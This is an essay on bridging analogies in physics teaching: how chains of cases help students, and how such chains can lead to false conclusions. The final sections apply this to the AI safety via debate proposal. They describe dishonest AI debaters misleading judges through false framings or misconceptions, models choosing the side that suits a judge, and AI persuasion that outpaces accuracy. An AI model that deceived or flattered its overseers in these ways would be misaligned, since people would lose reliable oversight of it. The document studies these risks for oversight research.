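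This finding is weaker evidence against bridging than it first appears. The foam pad and the flexible board are very similar, but they serve a different purpose from the analogies that Chiu and Lin compared. The board is there to convince a student who doesn't believe that the spring has anything to do with tables, rather than to teach something new about tables, so it has to resemble the cases on either side of it. The finding is a better argument against adding more bridges once the student has accepted the connection.

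Podolefsky and Finkelstein (2007) studied what they call layered analogies in lessons on electromagnetic waves, such as light and radio. Some students learned from two analogies, waves on a string and sound waves, together with an abstract graph of a wave. They gave significantly more sophisticated explanations than students who had only the analogies or only the graph.

The graph presumably helps because the same curve can describe all the cases, much as F = kx describes both the spring and the table. The curve's height represents how far the string has moved, the air pressure in a sound wave, or the strength of the electric field in a light wave. A student shown only the string might conclude that something in a light wave moves up and down.

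This study tested each part of a combination separately, which the classroom trials of bridging didn't do. The combination worked better than either part alone. If bridging lessons work the same way, the bridges and the microscopic model may each look weak when tested alone, and a trial that removed one of them could underestimate what it adds to the other. A researcher would need four versions of the lesson: one with both, one with neither, one with only the bridges, and one with only the model.

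Clement also describes a curriculum on electric circuits that spreads its analogies over many small steps. Students who think that only a battery can power a circuit see a bulb light up briefly when a large capacitor, a device that stores charge, discharges through it. The teacher then compares the capacitor to a pressurised tyre letting out air, which gives students the start of a new explanation. Classes that used the curriculum gained much more than control groups, and female students' confidence rose disproportionately. This curriculum, too, combined analogies with surprising demonstrations, so the gains can't be attributed to the analogies alone.

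## How a chain from a correct intuition can lead to a false conclusion

The bridging lessons in these trials all led to conclusions that physicists accept, so the trials can't show whether students would follow a similar chain to a false conclusion, though they might well do so. Inferring "A is like C" from "A is like B" and "B is like C", which is called analogical transitivity, is only plausible reasoning. It can fail even when the anchor is true and every link looks sound.

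A chain of analogies that starts from a correct intuition can fail in at least four ways. Successive links may rest on different similarities. The conclusion may depend on the quantity that changes along the chain. The learner may be right about the anchor for a reason that doesn't apply to the other cases. Or the learner may carry over features of the anchor that the target lacks.

### When the likeness changes between links

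A block of ice melts more slowly when wrapped in a blanket, but a chain of analogies can lead to the opposite conclusion. The chain starts from the correct intuition that a fire melts ice. A hot-water bottle is like a fire because both give off heat, and a blanket is like a hot-water bottle because both keep you warm in bed, so the blanket should make the ice melt faster. But a blanket gives off no heat of its own. It only slows the flow of heat, whether from a warm person to the cooler air or from warmer air to the ice.

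Both comparisons are fair, but they concern different things. A learner can easily miss this, because people call both a blanket and a hot-water bottle "warm".

*Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts* (Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues, 1988) describes a similar mistake that medical students make about the heart. As you stretch a single fibre of skeletal muscle, the kind that moves the limbs, the tension it can produce rises, levels off and then falls. The heart's output also rises and levels off as the heart fills with more blood, but in a living body it doesn't fall again at large volumes. Students commonly assume that it does, and conclude that a heart fails because it has stretched too far. Some physicians and textbooks make the same mistake. The paper explains that the heart fails because of a problem in the processes that activate the muscle, and that it enlarges because it is failing.

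The students' reasoning amounts to a chain from a skeletal fibre to a heart fibre to the whole heart. The two fibres are both muscle, and the heart's graph has a similar shape to a fibre's, at least up to the plateau. Neither similarity is a reason to expect the heart's output to fall. But Spiro and colleagues think such similarities strengthen each other in a student's mind. Volume seems to correspond to length, which makes the similar graphs look meaningful, and the similar graphs in turn make volume seem more like length.

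### Pushing a box across smoother and smoother floors

A chain can also fail when every step relies on the same similarity. Suppose a student wonders whether a spacecraft far from any planet or star must run its engine to keep a steady speed. The student knows that a heavy box on a rough floor stops soon after you stop pushing it, so a teacher, or a debater who wanted to mislead, could start the chain with the box.

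A 10-kilogram box weighs 98 newtons. On a level floor, the friction on a sliding box is its weight multiplied by the coefficient of friction, a number that depends on the two surfaces and is lower for slippery ones. To keep the box moving at a steady speed, you have to push as hard as friction pushes back. The last column of the table shows how far the box slides if you let go of it at 2 metres per second.

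| Coefficient of friction | Push needed | Distance it slides after you let go |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 newtons | 0.4 m |
| 0.1 | 9.8 newtons | 2 m |
| 0.01 | 0.98 newtons | 20 m |
| 0 | none | it never stops |

"It needs a push to keep moving" is true of the three floors with friction, and it would still be true if the teacher added more, smoother floors that had some friction. It is false when there is no friction. A student who accepted every step and then applied the sentence to the spacecraft would get the wrong answer, even though the sentence was true in all the earlier cases.

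The sentence fails because the push depends on friction, which the chain reduces. Saying that the box needs a push means only that the push is greater than zero, and a quantity can be greater than zero at every earlier step and still be zero at the end.

The step to zero friction, which makes the sentence false, is also easy to overlook because it changes the push less than any other step in the table. Lowering the coefficient from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the push by about 39 newtons, while lowering it from 0.01 to zero reduces it by less than one.

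Whether the chain misleads depends on the target as well as the steps. The same chain would work for a puck on real ice, which needs a small push to keep its speed. The ice belongs in the series because it has some friction. The spacecraft does not belong there because it has no friction to overcome.

### Galileo's ramps and what stays constant

Galileo reached the right conclusion about motion by similar steps. In the usual textbook version, a ball rolls down one ramp and up another with negligible friction. A ball released 1 metre above the bottom climbs to a height of 1 metre on the second ramp. If that ramp rises 1 metre for every 2 metres of its length, the ball travels 2 metres along it. On a ramp that rises 1 metre in 10, it travels 10 metres, and on one that rises 1 metre in 100, it travels 100. If the second ramp is level, the ball never gets back to its starting height, so it keeps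 rolling.

This chain could also mislead students. The ball eventually stops on every tilted ramp but not on the level one, just as an object needs a push to keep moving on every floor except one without friction. Galileo avoids the mistake by relying on the height the ball reaches, which is the same for every tilted ramp.

On every floor, it is also true that the push equals the friction when the speed is steady. If the student applies this to the spacecraft, they will correctly conclude that zero friction means zero push. The same series of floors can therefore support a true conclusion or a false one, depending on what the student takes from it.

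This suggests that any chain can be tested by identifying what stays constant along it and checking whether the conclusion follows from that. The chain for the book on the table passes because the upward force equals the book's weight however stiff the support is. If the effect shrinks along with the quantity that changes, as the push on the box does, the chain shows only that the effect exists for cases within the series, not that any of it remains when the quantity reaches zero.

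The test's reliability depends on how well the learner understands the cases. A student who thinks that a table pushes up less than a spring under the same weight, because the table sinks less, will wrongly conclude that the force shrinks from one case to the next.

A property can also hold in every case so far and then change. Water is liquid at 20, 10 and 1 degrees Celsius, but it normally freezes below zero. Someone who had seen only the warmer cases might think that water is always liquid. So a learner needs a reason why the property stays the same, as well as examples. For the ball, the reason is that energy is conserved, and for the book, it is that the forces on an object at rest add up to zero.

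Philosophers who study analogical arguments also ask for a reason. Paul Bartha, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on analogy, sets two conditions. First, in the familiar case, the features shared with the target must be clearly connected to the feature being inferred. Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference between the cases. The argument about the spacecraft fails the second condition because moving things need a push in the familiar case only to overcome friction, and the spacecraft has none.

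John Norton, a philosopher of science, doubts that any general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones. In Norton's view, an analogy supports a conclusion only when some fact about the particular subject connects the two cases. For the spring and the table, that fact would be that solid objects deform elastically. If Norton is right, asking what stays constant is a useful way to look for the relevant fact, but an analogy that passes this test still needs that fact to support its conclusion.

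### Right about the anchor for the wrong reason

Dorothy was probably right about the loose spring between two carts only because the carts were symmetrical. An experiment on electric circuits from the early 1980s shows how people can apply a weak reason like this to a target problem.

The experimenters taught some people to think of a battery as a raised tank of water. If you stack one tank on top of another, the water stands twice as high, which doubles the pressure and the flow. If you put the tanks side by side, the flow is the same as from one tank, because pressure depends on the height of the water and not on the amount. Similarly, two identical batteries connected end to end drive more current than one does, but connected side by side they drive the same current as one.

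A student who thinks that more tanks always mean more flow will be right about stacked tanks and batteries connected end to end, but wrong about tanks or batteries arranged side by side. A teacher who checked only the stacked tanks would think the student's intuition was a reliable anchor.

The experimenters had expected the tanks to be especially helpful for batteries connected side by side, but they weren't. People taught with tanks were right about the voltage 40% of the time, compared with 64% for people taught to picture the current as a crowd of running mice, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The tank group also answered only 35% of the questions about water flow correctly, so they may have applied the analogy properly but carried over their mistakes about water. The group had only five people, so the percentages are very rough.

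### Features that the target doesn't have

Students can understand the anchor well and still make errors. In a related experiment, the same researchers asked students how they pictured electric current. Seven consistently pictured flowing water and, when tested, understood how water behaves. Eight consistently pictured a moving crowd. The water group did better on circuits with two batteries, while the crowd group did better on circuits with two resistors, which limit the current.

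In the crowd picture, a resistor is a gate, and people can easily see that two gates side by side let more of the crowd through. In the water picture, a resistor is a narrow stretch of pipe, which people tend to see as an obstacle. They then tend to assume that two obstacles must reduce the flow however they are arranged, which is wrong for resistors side by side.

The same difference appeared among people who had been taught one of the analogies. Of the answers from people taught the crowd analogy, 93% put the current through two resistors in parallel at least as high as the current through one, compared with 63% from people taught the water analogy. This was a generous standard, because the current through two is actually higher. Still, the result is some of the better evidence that an analogy can cause particular errors, because it compares people who learned the same subject through different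 analogies.

The evidence from school chemistry is more striking but establishes the cause less well. Clement describes work by Harrison and Treagust (1996) with students in grades 8 to 10, many of whom thought that atoms were alive and divided like cells. Harrison and Treagust blamed the analogies used in teaching. Harrison (1996), in *Conceptual change in secondary chemistry*, reports interviews with 48 students in the same grades. Some confused atoms with cells because both have a nucleus, and others believed that an atom's electron shells enclose and protect it. The shared word "nucleus" may have caused as much confusion as any comparison a teacher made. There was also no comparison group that had learned about atoms without analogies, and one would be hard to find.

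In *Should Different Types of Analogies Be Treated Differently in Instruction?*, Else, Clement and Ramirez (2003) observed this kind of error in a middle-school biology course. One lesson used an ear of corn to show that the body's cells are packed closely together. After the lesson, which included discussion, the share of students who drew cells this way rose from 52% to 73%. But some students also concluded that their cells had hard shells or small indentations, like corn kernels.

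Another lesson compared a fire with mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food. Both use oxygen and fuel and produce carbon dioxide and water. One student said that the cell needs the water "to put out the fire!" This would be a sensible inference if the cell really contained a fire.

Students made very few errors of this kind when they compared blood vessels with a town's water pipes. Else and colleagues suggest that the students already knew something about blood vessels and could reject matches that made no sense. If so, students are most likely to make these errors when the target is unfamiliar.

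The pipe analogy can still mislead more advanced students. The medical students described by Spiro and colleagues knew that blood vessels are flexible and household pipes are rigid, but they often explained the effects of flexibility as if vessels were pipes. They thought flexibility mattered only because a vessel could change its width, which is what mainly determines resistance in a pipe. A vessel's stretchiness also affects the pulsing flow of blood in a way that has no counterpart in ordinary plumbing.

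Spiro and colleagues list eight ways in which single analogies lead to misconceptions, and conclude that an analogy can help a beginner but hinder later learning. They collected their examples from studies with other aims and don't report how many students had each misconception, so their work is better evidence that these errors happen than of how often they happen.

### How many links a chain can have

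Clement suggests that bridging works because two small steps are easier to understand than one large one. But an easier step isn't necessarily more likely to be correct, and the risks of error in each step add up over the chain.

Suppose a direct comparison between anchor and target has a 50% chance of being right. A teacher puts a bridge between them, and each of the two links has a 90% chance of being right. If errors in the links are independent, the chance that both hold is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. With seven links at 90% each, the chance that they all hold drops to 48%, slightly below that of the direct comparison, and with ten links it is 35%.

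Adding more bridges normally makes each step smaller, which should also make each link safer. But for the whole chain to become reliable, the risk of error in each link has to fall faster than the size of the step. Suppose the risk only shrinks in proportion to the step, starting from the 50% risk of the direct comparison. Two links would then have a risk of 25% each, and the chance that both hold would be 56%. With ten links at 5% each, the chance that all hold would be 60%, and no number of links would raise it above about 61%.

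A longer chain is more reliable than a shorter one only if replacing a step with two half-sized steps leaves each with less than half the original risk of error. This sometimes happens. For example, a person may be unsure whether a table pushes up on a book, but almost certain that if a flexible board pushes up on it, a slightly stiffer board does too.

The links in a chain often rest on the same assumptions, so their errors aren't independent. Suppose ten links all depend on one assumption that has a 90% chance of being true, and nothing else can go wrong. The whole chain then has a 90% chance of holding, compared with 35% if each link independently had a 90% chance. The chain of supports under the book is somewhat like this, since every link depends on the idea that solid objects give a little under a load.

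Dependence between links can also make a chain much less reliable. Suppose exactly one of the ten links is false, and it is equally likely to be any of them. Each link still has a 90% chance of being true, but the chance that all ten are true is zero.

If each of ten links is 90% likely to hold and nothing else is known, the chance that they all hold could be anything from 0% to 90%. For two such links, it is between 80% and 90%. This is a good reason to prefer short chains, especially when nobody knows how the errors are related.

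These figures give the chance that every link holds, but the conclusion can be true even if a link fails. The expert who compared a spring to a bending rod correctly predicted that the wide spring would stretch more, even though springs stretch mainly by twisting.

### The heap of sand

The sorites paradox, which dates from ancient Greece, is the best-known example of a chain with too many links. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap. If you take one grain away from a heap, it is still a heap. Applying this step 9,999 times leads to the false conclusion that a single grain is a heap.

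Every step seems almost certain, but if each had an independent 99.99% chance of being right, the chance that they were all right would be about 37%. In this case, at least one step must be wrong, or less than completely true, because a single grain isn't a heap. Philosophers still disagree about how to describe the failure.

The mistake is easier to find in the chain of smoother floors than in the heap argument. The box stops needing a push to keep moving at exactly zero friction, so a student who suspects a mistake can find it at the end of the chain. "Heap" is a vague word with no obvious boundary, so no single grain seems to be the one that matters.

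We can find the flaw in both arguments by asking what stays constant. The heap argument keeps reducing the number of grains, but whether a pile is a heap depends largely on that number, just as the push depends on friction.

A sceptical student could fairly ask whether the lesson about the book on the table is also a sorites argument, since it moves from a soft spring to a hard table by steps that each seem harmless. To answer this, the teacher has to point out that the upward force doesn't shrink from one step to the next.

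### Warnings and corrective analogies

The obvious remedy is to tell learners where an analogy breaks down. This is one of the six steps in Shawn Glynn's "Teaching with Analogies" method, which also has the teacher explain how the two cases correspond. Gray and Holyoak's *Teaching by Analogy* gives similar advice, using the example of a cell compared with a restaurant kitchen, in which cooks prepare dishes much as parts of the cell called ribosomes make proteins. The comparison is useful, but a teacher should know that it doesn't extend to how cells reproduce, which is by splitting in two.

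Warning students about an analogy's limits doesn't always prevent false inferences. In the lesson with the ear of corn, the book and the teachers told students to look only at how the kernels were arranged and to ignore features such as colour and hardness, but some students still listed hard shells. Clement cites a later chapter by Else and colleagues (2008) as finding that students may still draw false inferences after a class has discussed an analogy's limits. Spiro and colleagues found much the same with medical students, who tended over time to remember the analogy and forget the qualifications.

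A warning about a misleading analogy may fail because it gives the learner nothing to use in the analogy's place. A medical student who hears that blood vessels aren't like pipes still has only the pipe analogy to reason with. Spiro and colleagues therefore recommend countering a misleading analogy with a second one that is correct on the points the first gets wrong.

Spiro and colleagues' main example is a muscle fibre, which contracts when thousands of tiny arms inside it pull on neighbouring strands. Teachers often compare the arms to the oars of a rowing crew. This shows many small parts working back and forth, but it wrongly suggests that they all pull at once and that the whole fibre moves in one direction. Spiro and colleagues add two crews facing each other in the same boat to show that the pull is towards the middle. They then add a turnbuckle, a fitting that draws two rods together,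 to show that the fibre can shorten only so far. A woven finger trap, like the fibre, gets thinner as you stretch it and has a maximum length. Finally, they use a galley whose officer calls out which rowers should row to show that only some of the arms pull at any moment.

Learners keep all these pictures and use whichever suits the question. The turnbuckle, for example, can't replace the rowers, because it has nothing that corresponds to the tiny arms. When Spiro and colleagues described the method, they hadn't completed formal tests of it and had only informal evidence that it worked.

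Unlike a bridge, a corrective analogy should differ from the earlier one where the earlier one misleads. A student who has reasoned from the box to the wrong conclusion about the spacecraft doesn't need an example with another floor, even a smoother one. Galileo's ramps might help, because they direct attention to something that stays the same.

Extra analogies also give learners more to keep in mind. Gray and Holyoak point to research suggesting that analogies may harm some less able students, and they recommend making comparisons as easy to follow as possible. In a study they describe by Bean and colleagues (1990), high school students learned about cells by comparison with a factory. Students who had a picture, a guide to the main correspondences and direct teaching about how the parts matched did better on a test than students who had only the guide. This suggests that careful explanation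 helps, but the study doesn't show whether such explanation prevents false inferences.

Students can also learn by criticising a wrong version of the target itself. After the comparison with water pipes, some students in the biology course built models in which large and small blood vessels alternated along the path from the heart. Their teachers drew this version next to two others, one of them correct, and asked the classes to vote on the three and then discuss them. In each class, 80% to 92% of students chose the correct version. Students then worked out that a small vessel straight after a large one would have to take too much blood. In two of the three classes, with some prompting, they also worked out that the pressure might burst it.

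Else and colleagues think that much of the learning came from this discussion and not from the analogy, though they had no comparison group and so can't say how much. But the students found the fault by thinking about how blood would flow through the vessels, without having to decide whether blood vessels were like pipes.

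## Whether AI debaters can find and extend a judge's correct intuitions

When a physics teacher uses a spring to help students see that a table pushes up on a book, the teacher knows the right answer, and the students know this. Someone judging a debate between two AI systems doesn't know which system to trust. Each argues that it is right, both may know far more than the judge, and the judge has to pick one.

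### How debate is supposed to work

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to check directly. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

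A debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are up to a million. The answer is 78,498, but one system claims 78,500. Its opponent asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. Since the total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong, and the opponent picks a wrong one to split again. After about twenty halvings, the dispute concerns a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

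Irving and colleagues generalise this in a theorem. If the debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only a modest amount of work can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if doing so would take impractically long. They present the theorem as an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether debate works with human judges.

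### Why the honest debater can lose

The judge in the prime number debate only has to be right about one small question at the end. But a judge with a misconception may be wrong about that question. Suppose two systems debate whether a table pushes up on a book, and the judge thinks of tables as barriers. The honest debater can narrow the dispute to whether a stationary object can push on anything, but this only leads to the misconception, because the judge is sure that it can't.

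Irving and colleagues ask whether any reply will work if one debater opens with a false statement that the judge already believes, since the reply may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. People are also prone to belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion.

A small experiment by Irving and colleagues suggests how debate can fail. Two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing a few pixels to an image classifier that couldn't see the rest. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy to 88.9%, from 59.4% when the pixels were random. The lies that still succeeded were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9, and it was easy, for example, to pass off a 5 as an 8. The researchers think this happened because the debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest one couldn't point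 to the dark gap that rules out an 8.

In the original debate proposal, each system chooses which answer to defend, so a system trained to win may abandon a true answer that judges don't believe. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, let language models choose a side after reading a description of the judge. The models tended to choose the side that suited the judge, even when they had earlier favoured the other one.

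The closest test with physics used human debaters. At OpenAI in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (*Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, 2020) chose short questions that confuse most people, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on a question.

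Often the dishonest debater broke the problem down in a misleading way and then made claims that were individually true. The honest debater did worse when limited to attacking this argument than when making a positive one. This is some reason to think bridging could help, since a chain of cases is a positive argument that a judge can follow without first accepting the opponent's framing.

The ice cube shows what such a chain might look like. The honest debater could start with 90 grams of water in a very thin bag, hanging in the tub. Cutting the bag open presumably won't change the water level. Next, suppose the water in the bag freezes. It expands to about 98 millilitres and floats with 8 of them above the surface, but it still weighs 90 grams, so it pushes aside the same 90 millilitres as before. A bubble makes the ice bulkier and lifts more of it out of the water, but adds almost no weight.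 With or without the bubble, the level stays the same after the ice melts.

### Four premises

The case for using bridging in debate depends on four premises:

1. The judge holds a correct intuition that bears on the question and survives small changes to the case.
2. The honest debater can find it.
3. The judge will accept each link between that intuition and the disputed answer.
4. The judge accepts true links more readily than false ones.

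If all four premises hold, an honest debater has a good chance of winning with a truth that sounds absurd at first. If only the first three hold, bridging would make debaters more persuasive without making verdicts more accurate, because a dishonest debater could also build a chain of analogies. Whether the last premise holds depends largely on how well an opponent can counter a faulty chain.

No published experiment appears to have tested bridging analogies in debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reviews earlier debate experiments and mentions none that did. The evidence for the premises therefore comes from research on other questions.

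### Anchors for things nobody has touched

The best anchors in mechanics are cases people can feel, such as pressing down on a spring. Most questions that people would want AI systems to debate don't involve anything people can feel, but some probably have other kinds of anchors.

In the Monty Hall problem, a prize is behind one of three doors. You pick a door. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it and offers you a swap. Swapping wins two times in three, though most people think it makes no difference. If there are a hundred doors and the host opens 98 empty ones, leaving yours and one other, swapping looks much more attractive. A debater could work down from there to fifty doors, ten and finally three. With n doors, your first pick is right one time in n, and opening empty doors doesn't change that. Swapping therefore wins (n − 1)/n of the time,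 which is 99% with a hundred doors, 90% with ten and 67% with three.

This anchoring intuition does not come from muscular experience, and the chain of analogies holds down to three doors. But with two doors, the host has none to open, and swapping wins only half the time. A judge who had learned only that "swapping is better" would be wrong about the two-door case, just one step beyond the disputed three-door case.

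Some anchors give the right answer for a partly wrong reason. One claim in a debate experiment about COVID-19 was that homemade cloth masks block infectious aerosols less well than surgical masks. A debater could compare the masks to a coarse and a fine sieve. The conclusion is right, but mask fibres also catch particles small enough to fit through the gaps between them, which a sieve can't do. If the judge is then asked which size of particle gets through most easily, they will wrongly say the smallest.

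Many factual questions have no anchoring intuition. One debate in Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment was about whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or concerned only exploratory research. A judge who thinks such aircraft never existed needs evidence such as a photograph of Concorde or a flight timetable. No series of intermediate cases leads from everyday experience to what a government did. Bridging is probably useful only where the answer follows from a mechanism or structure that the judge can work through, as in much of physics, mathematics and perhaps economics.

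### Anchors that nobody has certified

Even where a good anchor exists, someone has to recognize it. The Massachusetts group knew the physics and still needed a diagnostic test and years of classroom trials to identify good anchors. A debate judge can check only how sure they feel, and people feel sure of their misconceptions too. One debater can appeal to the judge's belief that springs push back, and the other to the belief that a shelf just holds things up, and both beliefs may seem equally obvious to the judge.

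A judge's confidence is some evidence that the verdict is right. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people who judged debates were right 61.3% of the time after reading them. Among verdicts given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, 74.0% were right. Among those with a confidence of at least 85, which made up only 27.6% of all verdicts, 75.0% were right. Since a quarter of even these verdicts were wrong, high confidence isn't enough to establish that a judge's intuition is a correct anchor.

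*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) addresses a more general form of the problem, in which a judge is wrong about some small share of questions and nobody knows which. It proposes letting one debater overrule the judge's answers on up to that share of questions. The other debater can then win only with an argument that would hold even if those answers were wrong.

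If the rule were applied to bridging, an honest debater shouldn't rely on a single anchor. For the book on the table, the debater might use both the spring and Jacob's experience of holding up a pile of books. If the judge's intuition about one were mistaken, the other might still support the conclusion.

The Institute points out a gap in the proposal. A judge may be wrong about only 1% of the questions people normally ask, but trained debaters may not ask normal questions. This judge gets 100 out of 10,000 everyday questions wrong, and a dishonest debater needs only one of them as an anchor.

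A reader of the post asked how anyone could measure the judge's error rate on questions with no known answers. The reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes provide better answers to compare with. Otherwise, developers could allow for more and more errors until the system stopped being useful, then back off a little. The resulting allowance would depend on what is practical and might have little to do with how often judges are wrong. Anchors raise the same difficulty, because physicists can certify them for mechanics, but debate would be most valuable on questions that no person can yet answer.

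### Whether a debater can question the judge

Brown and Clement's tutors asked students what they thought and chose the next case based on their answers. In the original debate game, the judge says nothing until the end, so a debater has to guess what the judge believes.

In a later experiment, described in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) let judges question the debaters, who could quote from a story that the judges couldn't read. Debate improved the judges' accuracy, whereas earlier one- and two-turn debates on the same reading questions hadn't. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), the 2023 team attributed the difference to the judges' questions, the longer debates and the judges' complete lack of access to the story. The experiment changed all three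 at once, so it can't show how much the questions contributed.

In the COVID-19 experiment, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), judges also had a turn in each of three rounds to ask questions or request clarification. A judge who asks "But what would the table push with?" reveals a good deal about their thinking to both debaters. A debater could presumably also end its own turn with a question. But three rounds leave room for little more than an anchor, a bridge and the target, so a debater couldn't try again if the judge objected to the bridge. In Carro and colleagues' more restrictive 2026 format, judges read finished debates with three turns of up to 100 words on each side, and the debaters didn't know what the judges believed.

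Barnes and Christiano's group added a form of cross-examination, but it lets a debater question a copy of the opponent and doesn't involve the judge's beliefs.

Letting each debater ask the judge a few questions would be an easy change, and language models can probably use the answers. In *Using an LLM to Investigate Students' Explanations on Conceptual Physics Questions*, Savage and Rebello (2025) had GPT-4o, now an old model, grade written answers to three questions about energy and momentum. Its grades differed from those of human graders by 0–3%. The wrong ideas in the students' explanations also differed from the wrong answers offered on the multiple-choice version, so a written reply can reveal beliefs that a fixed list of options misses. In *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue*, Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) used one fine-tuned model to propose plausible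 misconceptions, a search to pick those closest to the dialogue, and another model to rank them. This method predicted misconceptions better than the baseline models did.

These systems look for wrong ideas, but a debater building a bridging analogy has to find a correct intuition that holds up when the case changes. To detect a brittle anchor like Dorothy's, the model would have to ask about a slightly altered case, and debate formats don't provide for that.

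The judge's answers to a debater's questions would be as useful to a dishonest debater as to an honest one. The models that chose the side that suited the judge had only a description of the judge, and a debater who could ask questions would know much more.

### Language models as makers of analogies

A language model can write many bridging analogies in the time a teacher takes to think of one, so a debater is unlikely to run out of them. *Unlocking Scientific Concepts* (2025) studies how well model-written analogies help students understand science and how useful they are in classrooms. But helping someone understand an idea is easier than getting them to believe it. Adam, for example, understood the springy table but wasn't convinced by it.

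Choosing among the fifty cases is harder. Experienced researchers chose badly until they tested their cases on students. A developer could run such tests quickly by asking online participants to answer questions and rate their confidence, much as in the 1989 diagnostic test. Language models could also replace people in a first round of testing.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, wrote debates about detective stories and changed one side's arguments, for example by adding jargon, logical fallacies or length. They kept a changed debate only if it swayed at least one of six language models towards that side and none away from it. When 369 people judged the debates, the changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. Arguments screened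 with models can therefore move people, but nobody showed people the rejected debates, so it isn't clear that the screening helped.

### Whether judges accept what they did not believe

Experiments on judges who start out wrong come closest to testing whether a judge will accept each link, although the debaters used ordinary arguments rather than bridging analogies. Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. In consultancy, where a single AI system argues for an answer that may be right or wrong, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

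The judges who most resemble students with a misconception are those who were wrong and sure of it. Of the judges who started with a wrong answer, debate corrected 33.3% of those with at least 70% confidence and 61.5% of those with less than 40% confidence. Consultancy corrected 41.9% of the more confident group, though the difference from debate could easily be due to chance.

When a lone consultant argued for the truth against a judge's wrong answer, which is roughly a teacher's position, the judge ended up right 74.7% of the time. But when a lone consultant argued against a right answer, the judge abandoned it about half the time. Debate protects judges from being misled in this way, but the honest debater then has to persuade them while someone else argues the opposite. None of the classroom trials of bridging included such an opponent.

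Carro and colleagues (2026) tested debate on questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. Their judges started further from the truth, with only 41.3% accuracy beforehand, which is worse than guessing. Debate raised accuracy to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same. The researchers also asked a separate group a related question instead of the one debated, for the same purpose as a transfer problem in the classroom trials. In that group, 58.4% were right, which wasn't significantly better than chance.

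Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote among several judges as one remedy for belief bias. In the 2026 experiment, voting raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, and giving confident judges more weight raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%. Voting helps if judges make different mistakes, but it won't help much with the table problem, because three quarters of Clement's chemistry students made the same mistake.

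Barnes and Christiano's group wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate. Students in Clement's bridging classes scored about 80% on forces from static objects, after a much longer lesson. A debater would also face an opponent and would probably have to rely on an untested anchoring intuition.

Older debate experiments provide less evidence about false beliefs because they mostly tested judges who lacked information. According to Carro and colleagues, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate when only the debaters could see a text, while Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer directly when everyone had the same information. In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate helped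 only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works better when it supplies information the judge lacks than when it has to change a belief the judge already holds. A student who denies that the table pushes already holds such a belief.

### Persuasion without a test of truth

AI systems are persuasive enough to change minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations, mostly about British policy questions. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human persuader. AI was also more than three times as effective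 as professional canvassers at raising donations.

None of this measures whether people moved towards the truth, because policy positions have no correct answer to check against and nobody argued the other side. The results also give some reason to worry. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

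The AI systems also persuaded people by a method quite unlike bridging. They wrote about 294 words per reply and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues held them to human length and speed, they made about 12 claims and did no better than coached debaters. A bridging lesson gives someone a few cases and time to think about each. The study can't show whether AI systems are good at bridging, because the researchers had instructed them to provide information. A debate with a limit of 100 words per turn would remove much of the advantage the AI systems did show.

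A chain of analogies also relies on the judge, who can make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) offers a way to account for such mistakes when a person checks a model's answer step by step. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. In a bridging chain, the check is the judge's comparison of two neighbouring cases, and Clement's trials don't show how often that comparison lets a false claim through.

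### What a language model would find obvious

In practice, the judge will often be another language model, since human time is expensive. A model has never pressed on a spring, so the nearest thing it has to an intuition is probably an answer that it gives immediately, with high confidence, and keeps giving when someone rewords the question or changes an irrelevant detail. By this definition a model can have anchors, and they are much easier to test than a student's. A researcher could test a model on a thousand variations of the two-cart problem in an afternoon and see which ones it gets wrong.

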